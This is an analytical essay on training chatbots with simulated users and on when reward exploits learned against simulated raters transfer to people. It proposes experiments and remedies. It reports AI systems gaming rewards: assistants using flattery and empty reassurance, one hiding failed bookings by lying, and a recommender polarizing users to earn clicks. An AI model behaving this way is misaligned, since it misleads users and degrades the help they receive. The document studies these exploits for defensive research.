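Researchers at Tencent used simulated feelings to make an assistant more empathetic. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had designed the simulator to test assistants, and described it in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. Each simulated user has a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise or wanting to hear that they are not at fault.

After every reply from the assistant, the simulator goes through five steps:

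1. It works out what the assistant was trying to express.
2. It judges whether the reply suits the user's goal and hidden intention.
3. It writes down the user's thoughts and feelings about the reply.
4. It converts these into a number from −10 to +10 and adds it to the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100.
5. It writes the user's next message in a tone that fits the new score. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score the user leaves.

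Wang and colleagues built RLVER on this simulator and used the final score divided by 100 as the reward. For example, if a user starts at 50 and four replies change the score by +6, +8, −3 and +9, the conversation ends at 70 and the reward is 0.70. Raising that user from 50 to 100 would take at least five replies.

The researchers call these rewards "verifiable". Anyone can read the reasoning behind a score, but unlike the answer to a math problem, the score can't be checked against anything outside the model.

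The prompt for the update includes the current emotion score, so the simulated user's mood could affect how it rates a reply. The same reply might raise the score by 8 points for a user at 80 but only 3 points for a user at 30. Researchers could test this more cleanly than with people by changing only the starting score and keeping the conversation the same.

Zhang and colleagues compared the simulator with human judgment. Four people read 100 conversation excerpts and predicted whether the user's emotion score should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average, and with one another 78.5% of the time. This is encouraging, but the four people were guessing how someone else would feel. Only the direction of the change counted, so if a reply would cheer a person up slightly and the simulator added 10 points, the two still matched.

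The team also reports a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion scores and an established questionnaire about relationships between counselors and clients. DeepSeek-V3, rather than any client, answered the questionnaire based on the simulated users' thoughts. It was also the team's default model for writing those thoughts, so the correlation mostly shows that the model is consistent with itself.

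### Did RLVER teach empathy?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 new ones. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing. The table gives the results for the best version, which writes out its reasoning before each reply.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score, support conversations | 13.3 | 79.2 |
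| Support conversations that reached the top score | 2% | 42% |
| Support conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Average final emotion score, casual chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Score on a math test | 77.8 | 76.6 |

The researchers checked for one kind of exploit, writing longer replies. Length didn't explain the gains, and they conclude that the assistant had learned genuine empathy.

Other results give some reason for doubt. Expressions of deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent and praise also increased, but advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare, even though the user secretly wants advice, analysis or help with self-reflection in 250 of the 500 training scenarios. In another 66, the user wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, so the assistant is rewarded for agreeing whether or not that is true.

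The researchers describe this simulated user as receptive to general encouragement, even when it doesn't serve the user's goal. If so, the assistant could exploit this to raise its reward by being warm to someone who needed practical help. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from this exploit. There is some evidence against it, because the little advice the assistant gave went from lowering the emotion score to raising it.

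Simulated users and model judges gave all of these scores, so it is unknown whether people would also feel better after talking to the trained assistant.

### Changing the simulator

Testing an assistant with a different simulator is cheaper than recruiting people, and it can expose habits that work on only one simulator. Wang and colleagues built a stricter version of their simulated user that never reveals its hidden intention and responds well only to replies that address that intention. Given the same replies, the stricter user reacted positively to 33.1% and the standard one to 52.4%.

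| Simulator used in training | Score with the standard user | Score with the strict user |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Strict | 66.4 | 44.7 |

The assistant trained with the standard user scored 19.6 points lower with the strict one. This is probably because the strict user gives lower scores in general, since the assistant trained with the strict user showed an even larger gap, 21.7 points, without ever having trained with the standard user. The drop therefore doesn't show that tricks learned from the standard user had stopped working. Both simulated users also ran on DeepSeek-V3, so tricks that exploit a weakness in that model could have worked on either one.

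Zhang and colleagues ran a tougher test by changing the model simulating the user. The assistants they tested scored an average of 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user, 58.3 with Gemini 2.5 and 64.8 with GPT-4o. Their rankings changed much less, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, so most of the disagreement seems to be in the overall level of the scores.

However, GPT-4o rewarded superficial reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave low scores to comfort that didn't engage with the cause of the problem. An assistant trained with GPT-4o could therefore learn to give this kind of reassurance, which would lower its scores from DeepSeek-V3.

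Other exploits do carry over between models. In the manipulation experiments, an assistant trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings in the advice scenario also lied consistently in a scenario where Llama supplies the ratings, hiding failed bookings from the user. Hiding bad news probably pleases many different raters, which may be why it carried over.

### New users with the same weakness

An experiment from 2021, before today's chatbots, shows how a learned exploit can spread to new users without providing any evidence about people. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) trained a program to recommend 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and it earned a point for every click.

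The five simulated users were little more than sets of click probabilities. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers also added a polarization rule that made partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing one from the other side, up to a maximum probability of 75%.

If the program shows this user only left-wing articles and nothing else changes, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If five right-wing articles are enough to push the user to the maximum, showing those first, followed by 25 left-wing ones, would raise the expected number to 5 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.75 = 19.25.

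The program learned this strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the recommendations to identify a user's politics, spent much of the second quarter showing articles from the opposing side, and then switched to articles from the user's own side. It didn't use the strategy on the centrist, on whom the rule had no effect. A simpler policy that didn't use this strategy earned similar rewards, but repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing one.

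Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested the program on four users that weren't included in its training, including one who clicked on 50% of left-wing articles and 5% of the rest. The program used the same strategy with all four. But these users differed from the training users only in their click probabilities, and the rule for how they polarized was the same.

Real readers may not follow that rule. If the left-wing user's clicks stayed at 40% after the five right-wing articles, the strategy would get 5 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.4 = 10.5 clicks, fewer than the 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea for the rule from research on social media, but they describe their version as greatly simplified and less informative about what would happen in a real system. The 100 new test scenarios for RLVER have a similar limitation because they introduce new characters but keep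 the same simulator.

### From a simulator to 201 people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant with simulated users and then tested it on people. GPT-4o-mini played users who needed help with a document, some code or a math problem, and Llama-3.1-8B was the assistant. To score a reply, the researchers let the simulated conversation run for a few more turns and calculated

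reward = task success + interactivity − length penalty

Task success measures how well the result matches a known answer or, for documents, an existing article. A separate language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. The simulated user keeps the conversation going but doesn't rate it, so the assistant has less opportunity to exploit a simulated user's feelings than in RLVER.

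The researchers then recruited 201 people through Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked for at least eight turns with the original model, the original model instructed to ask questions, or the trained assistant, without knowing which. Participants rated the conversation every three turns, and rated both the document and the conversation at the end.

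| Measure | Original model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated their document 9 to 10 out of 10 | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Participants who found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

Training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with the trained assistant than with the version that had only received instructions. That version asked many unnecessary questions.

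The percentages in the table are consistent with groups of about 60 people. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for document quality about one time in twenty, and as large as the one for engagement about one time in fifty. The document quality result is therefore borderline, and the engagement result is somewhat stronger. Still, habits learned with a simulated user seem to have helped real people. The time saved is especially useful evidence because it isn't a rating, and a charming manner alone probably wouldn't make people finish sooner.

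The training may also have taught the assistant to ask too many questions, since questions can raise the interactivity score even when they are unnecessary. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave a version trained on coding tasks a mix of ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on about 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10% for the original model. In the writing study, one participant complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

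If people enjoy being asked questions, needless ones could raise their ratings without improving their documents. An exploit learned in simulation would then also work on people. The study can't show whether this happened, because the same participants rated both the conversation and the document. The researchers could test for it by having independent readers grade the documents without knowing which assistant had helped, then checking whether needless questions raised satisfaction but not grades.

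None of these experiments measured how people respond to an exploit that an assistant learned from simulated ratings. Williams and colleagues decided against a study with real users because it would have been expensive and, in scenarios like theirs, possibly unethical. They cite instead a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotator feedback led models to convince people that wrong answers were right. That exploit works on people, but the models didn't learn it from simulated users, and it depends on people's difficulty in spotting mistakes, not on their mood.

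## When an exploit learned on simulated raters works on people

Whether an exploit learned on simulated ratings works on people depends first on whether mood and context shift simulated ratings in the same direction as human ratings, and on how strongly they do so.

### The cases compared

The table below borrows its cut-offs from HumanStudy-Bench, where Liu and colleagues count a simulated effect as too small if it is less than half the human one and too large if it is more than twice. They chose a factor of two because it is roughly the gap that large replication projects find between original and repeated studies. The last row comes from Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*

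| What changed | Study | Did people take the same test? | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotion added to a moral story | Saim and Jiang | Yes, but only four | Too large in five models, about matched in one, reversed in one |
| Question about feelings before a chance to punish | *Outraged AI* | Yes | About matched in one model, too large in three |
| Credibility label beside a headline | Hoq and Weninger | Yes | About matched in two models, too large in one |
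| A deliberately bad shopping assistant | Meshi and colleagues | Yes | Too little annoyance with a prompt alone |
| The word "consumers" before a question about trust | Saynova and colleagues | In an earlier study | Same direction in two models, absent in one, reversed in one |
| Order of questions about two politicians | Kang | In an earlier poll | Reversed in one small model |
| A scene that implies a mood, then a card game | Ho and colleagues | In an earlier study | No stable effect |
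| An instruction to feel fear, then a gamble | Tak and colleagues | No | Too large in one model |
| Typos in survey questions | Tjuatja and colleagues | In earlier research | Peculiar to models |

No row combines a mood from an unrelated source, people who took the same test, and ratings of an assistant. The rows closest to a mood effect have the weakest human comparisons.

Models also disagree with one another on the same material, so no single effect ratio applies to all simulated users. Knowing how well a model reproduces one effect doesn't help much in predicting how well it will reproduce another. In HumanStudy-Bench, 25% of the scores for agreement with people were above 0.9 and 31% were below 0.1, so simulations were often clearly right or clearly wrong. A developer would have to measure the ratio for the particular simulator and effect.

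### A model of transfer

A simple model shows why the ratio matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

Suppose an assistant can put effort x into influencing the user's mood or the context of the rating, for example by praising the user or mentioning something pleasant just before asking for feedback. This takes space and attention away from the task, which reduces the real help the user gets by cx²/2 points. The first bit of effort therefore takes away very little help, and each further bit takes away more. The effort raises people's ratings by bx and simulated ratings by kbx, where k is the effect ratio. The lost help lowers both ratings by the same amount.

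Training on simulated ratings maximizes kbx − cx²/2. A little more effort adds kb per unit and costs cx, so training settles where the two are equal:

x = kb/c

help lost = k²b²/(2c)

change in people's ratings = (b²/c) × (k − k²/2)

With b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the results are:

| Effect ratio | Effort | Help lost | Change in simulated ratings | Change in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
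| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 | +1.8 | −0.6 |

Suppose the developer then runs a live test, giving some real users the new assistant and others the old one, and compares their ratings. If the ratio is below 2, the new assistant gets higher ratings while helping people less, so the exploit looks like an improvement. If the ratio is above 2, the new assistant uses the exploit so heavily that its ratings fall, and the developer can detect the problem. The threshold is 2 for any values of b and c.

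An assistant trained on simulated raters raises people's ratings most when the simulator reproduces human mood effects exactly, because the assistant then learns the amount of mood-lifting that people rate highest. A more realistic simulator predicts human ratings better, but it doesn't stop the assistant from exploiting the ratings.

A live test can also fail to reveal an exploit above the threshold, because training usually improves other things as well. If training adds 1.0 point of help elsewhere and the ratio is 3, people's ratings rise by 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 points, and the launch would look successful to the developer even though total help falls by 0.8 points.

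One real result looks a little like the row for a ratio of 2. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant against a model that was only prompted to play the user. The assistant's score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time. But it won slightly more often than the untrained one on a benchmark of real requests, so it probably didn't become less helpful. Suh and colleagues think it had adapted to unrealistic user behavior, so the gain could have disappeared with people even if the assistant hadn't learned an exploit.

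### Where the model breaks

Real people probably get used to cheerfulness, or tire of it. If their ratings stop rising once effort reaches 2, for a maximum gain of 0.4, while simulated ratings keep rising, the threshold falls from 2 to about 1.4. A ratio of 2 then lowers people's ratings by 0.4 instead of leaving them unchanged, which makes overdone exploits easier to catch. If simulated ratings level off at the same point, for example because they reach the top of the scale, training stops there too and the loss never exceeds 0.2 points.

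Halving the exploit's cost, c, to 0.05 doubles the help lost at every ratio, because the assistant then uses the exploit more. In practice, a reply has room for only so much praise, and the first friendly sentence may not reduce help at all, or may even be part of good service. Agreeing with a user's false belief about their medication could make a reply much less helpful from the start.

The model also assumes that simulated users value real help as much as people do. If they don't, the relevant quantity is the ratio for mood divided by the ratio for help, so a test that measures only the ratio for mood could raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

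An assistant usually has several ways to influence a rating, and averaging their effect ratios can hide some of the lost help. If two of them reduce help as described above and both have a ratio of 1, the total loss is 0.4 points. If one has a ratio of 0 and the other 2, the average is still 1, but the loss is 0.8. This concern is realistic because the best-scoring simulation in HumanStudy-Bench produced effects of about the right size on average, but often on the wrong tests. When the exploits compete for the same few sentences, training will favor the one that simulated users overrate most relative to the help it displaces.

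If the ratio is zero, the assistant has no reason to learn the exploit. With a negative ratio, training rewards the opposite behavior, such as dampening the user's mood. If that behavior reduces help as much as the exploit does, a ratio of −1 leads to an effort of −2, a loss of 0.2 points of help and a fall of 0.6 in people's ratings. A large enough live test would detect that fall in ratings.

Some effects exist only in simulated users, so b is zero for people and the ratio is undefined. If a quirk raises simulated ratings by 0.2 per unit of effort, the assistant puts in 2 units and people lose 0.2 points of help with nothing in return. Such an exploit doesn't transfer to people, but it still makes the assistant worse. Models' sensitivity to typos shows that this can happen. Tjuatja and colleagues compared models trained on human feedback with versions that lacked that training. When typos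 and scrambled letters shifted the answers of both, the shifts were 81% larger on average in the trained models.

### Simulators that understate the effect

A simulated user that ignores mood is safe for the training run itself, but many developers later train on thumbs up and thumbs down from real users. The ratio in that later training is 1 by definition. In the model, an assistant that learned nothing harmful in simulation would then increase its effort to 2, and its help would fall by 0.2 points while its ratings rose.

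The earlier simulation would also have given false reassurance, since a developer who found no mood exploits might not look again. Williams and colleagues found that their assistant learned to target certain users even though they made up only 2% of the simulated population. If real users include a few whose ratings depend heavily on mood, a simulator based on the average user would leave them out.

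Suh and colleagues suggest collecting new conversations with people and retraining the simulator on them when it becomes unrealistic as the assistant changes. Retraining should improve most of the simulator's behavior, but it could also move the effect ratio for mood from 0 towards 1. The assistant would then start to learn an exploit that the old simulator didn't reward.

### A direct test

Researchers could measure the ratio and then check how it affects training. Participants would first win or lose a small bonus in a random draw, which should change their mood for a reason unrelated to the assistant. They would then read a short article about either a chatbot that leaked private messages or a neutral topic. Finally, they would rate a fixed set of replies, giving the overall rating either before or after a question about a weak point, such as length. Simulated users would get the same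 bonus result, article and form.

The assistant can't give bonuses, but it can bring up a topic or choose when to ask for feedback, so training could exploit the second and third effects directly. Some replies should contain a known mistake, to show how much people and simulated users value real help. Questions about mood should come last, because asking them first can change the other answers.

Each group needs about 15.7/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly 1,600 per group for d = 0.1 and 400 for d = 0.2. If participants are assigned by a separate coin toss for each of the three manipulations, the same 3,200 people would be enough for all three comparisons at d = 0.1.

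Hullman and colleagues cite a calculation that finding out whether one effect depends on another can take 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect, if the dependence is half as large as the main effect. At that rate, it would take about 51,000 people to learn whether bad luck in the draw matters less after a question about a weak point.

Detecting an effect also takes fewer people than estimating the effect ratio precisely. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the bonus shifts them by 0.2, and the simulated shift is known to be 0.4. With 1,600 people per group, the 95% interval for the human shift runs from about 0.06 to 0.34, which puts the effect ratio between about 1.2 and 6.5. The researchers would know that simulated users overreact, but not whether the ratio is above or below 2. Narrowing the range to 1.6–2.7 would take about 12,000 people per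 group.

If each participant also rates one reply before random assignment, and the ratings before and after correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first rating cuts the required number of participants by about a third. However, the first rating might anchor the second. Language-model predictions can also reduce the number needed, but *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) reports that in one application they added little once the researchers knew the earlier outcome.

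Simulated answers shouldn't be counted as extra participants because, as that paper warns, the result would estimate the effect for a mixture of people and models. Correcting the simulated estimate with people's answers, as Hullman and colleagues recommend, is safer. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) applies such a correction to trials in Sweden and Ghana and notes that poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. In this test, a corrected estimate could be used for the human side of the ratio, but the simulated side must stay uncorrected because the assistant trains on the uncorrected ratings.

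Repeated answers from one model aren't independent raters. They may be all that the model's developer needs, but they are little evidence about other simulators. For the moral stories, Saim and Jiang used thousands of situations, so each model's average shift is quite precise. But the seven models' averages for pleasant emotions differ so much that, if the models were a random sample of simulators, the 95% interval for the typical shift would run from about 0.15 to 1.0 points. More situations would barely narrow that interval. A claim about simulated users in general needs more models, prompts and personas, with the uncertainty calculated across them.

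The second half of the test would train two assistants from the same starting point. One would learn from simulated users' ratings of its full replies. The other would learn from ratings made after a program had removed praise and other mood-lifting text from its replies. New participants would then each complete a task with a randomly assigned assistant and rate that assistant. Graders who don't know which assistant helped would judge the finished work. If the first assistant gets higher ratings from people but produces worse work than the second, the exploit has transferred. Both assistants receive the rest of the training, so any general improvement from it can't mask the drop in work quality.

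Measuring whether an exploit makes people's work worse also takes large groups. If the quality of the work has a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a loss of 0.8 points takes about 100 people per group, a loss of 0.2 takes 1,600, and a loss of 0.05 takes 25,000. Mild exploits that still raise people's ratings are therefore the hardest to find by measuring help. Suh and colleagues needed fewer people because each participant compared two assistants side by side over at least five turns. That design would need fewer people here too, but seeing a plain reply next to a cheerful one might make people discount the cheerfulness.

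### Mixing simulators

One possible remedy is to train with several simulated users instead of one. If training averages the ratings of two simulated users with effect ratios of 0 and 3, the assistant faces a ratio of 1.5 and, in the model, gives up 0.45 points of help. Picking one of the two at random would lose 0.9 points on average. Averaging helps when simulated users err in different directions, but it can't remove an error they share.

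The best evidence on mixing models comes from Liu and colleagues, who drew each simulated participant in HumanStudy-Bench from one of ten models at random. The mixture scored 0.52 for reaching the same conclusions as people and 0.19 for matching the size of effects. On each measure, only one of the ten models beat it, so mixing is an easy way to avoid choosing a bad model. The mixture still scored far below what a rerun with people would.

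Training with varied users also seems to help assistants cope with new ones. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), assistants trained with forthcoming simulated users did about 11 percentage points worse when users withheld information. A small assistant trained with less forthcoming users did about as well with forthcoming users as an assistant trained with them. If ratings work the same way, the mixture should include simulated users who are hard to charm.

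Testing an assistant with simulators it wasn't trained with is useful but can mislead. With a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, Suh and colleagues' role-play assistant still scored 12 points higher than before training, although people saw no improvement. The same two judges rated every conversation, so changing the simulator couldn't reveal habits that pleased the judges. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did best with all five simulators, and people preferred it to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. *MIMESIS* also reports that training with a simulator built from human conversations produced a better assistant than training with GPT-5.5, based on tests with nine other simulators. All nine were language models, and Zhou and colleagues warn that agreement among simulators can't replace a check with people. They suggest having people repeat a smaller set of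 tasks, both easy and hard, that covers each domain.

### Recalibration

Another remedy is to adjust the simulator until it behaves more like people, usually by making its answers more realistic. This can make the effects it simulates less accurate. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. Showing the models answers from similar people brought the simulated answers closest to the real ones, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of climate-friendly action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

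A different prompt, which asked the models to reason from people's values and beliefs, reduced the error in eight of the nine. A developer who chose prompts by how realistic the answers looked would have picked the wrong one. Similarly, in survey experiments by Tjuatja and colleagues, models that matched people's opinions better were no better at matching their response biases.

More training data may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, including the different conditions of each experiment. In studies the model hadn't seen, its answers were 26% closer to the distribution of people's answers than the original model's were. That gain is substantial, but it measures how close the answers are, and the climate study shows why the shifts need a separate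 check.

Dividing each simulated shift by its measured ratio to the human shift would work only if that ratio held for other users and replies. Data on income and life satisfaction suggest that it may not. In the data Powdthavee analyzed, predicted satisfaction rose with income 1.1 to 1.3 times as steeply as people's actual satisfaction did. But *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports that four older models predicted similar slopes for richer and poorer countries, while the real slope was steeper in poorer ones. A single correction factor would then be wrong for both groups. This is only an analogy, because the slopes compare different people, not the same people in different moods.

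The right target for an adjustment depends on what the simulator is for. The effect ratio should be 1 if the simulator is meant to predict people's ratings, but if it supplies the reward, the ratio should be 0 for anything that shouldn't count, such as a bonus draw or question order. Developers could get closer to 0 by averaging ratings over several question orders, or by having the simulator rate a version of the reply with the praise removed. Deciding what shouldn't count is harder. Someone who has just lost a parent may want warmth more than information, and an assistant trained to leave out warmth would be less helpful to them.

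Any adjustment also becomes outdated as training changes the assistant and conversations move away from those the simulator learned from. Suh and colleagues warn that the assistant may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes in these unfamiliar conversations. They suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing for only a few turns, although this makes it harder for the assistant to learn habits whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question. A ratio measured on the old assistant's replies may not apply to the new one's, so researchers would need to measure it again after training.
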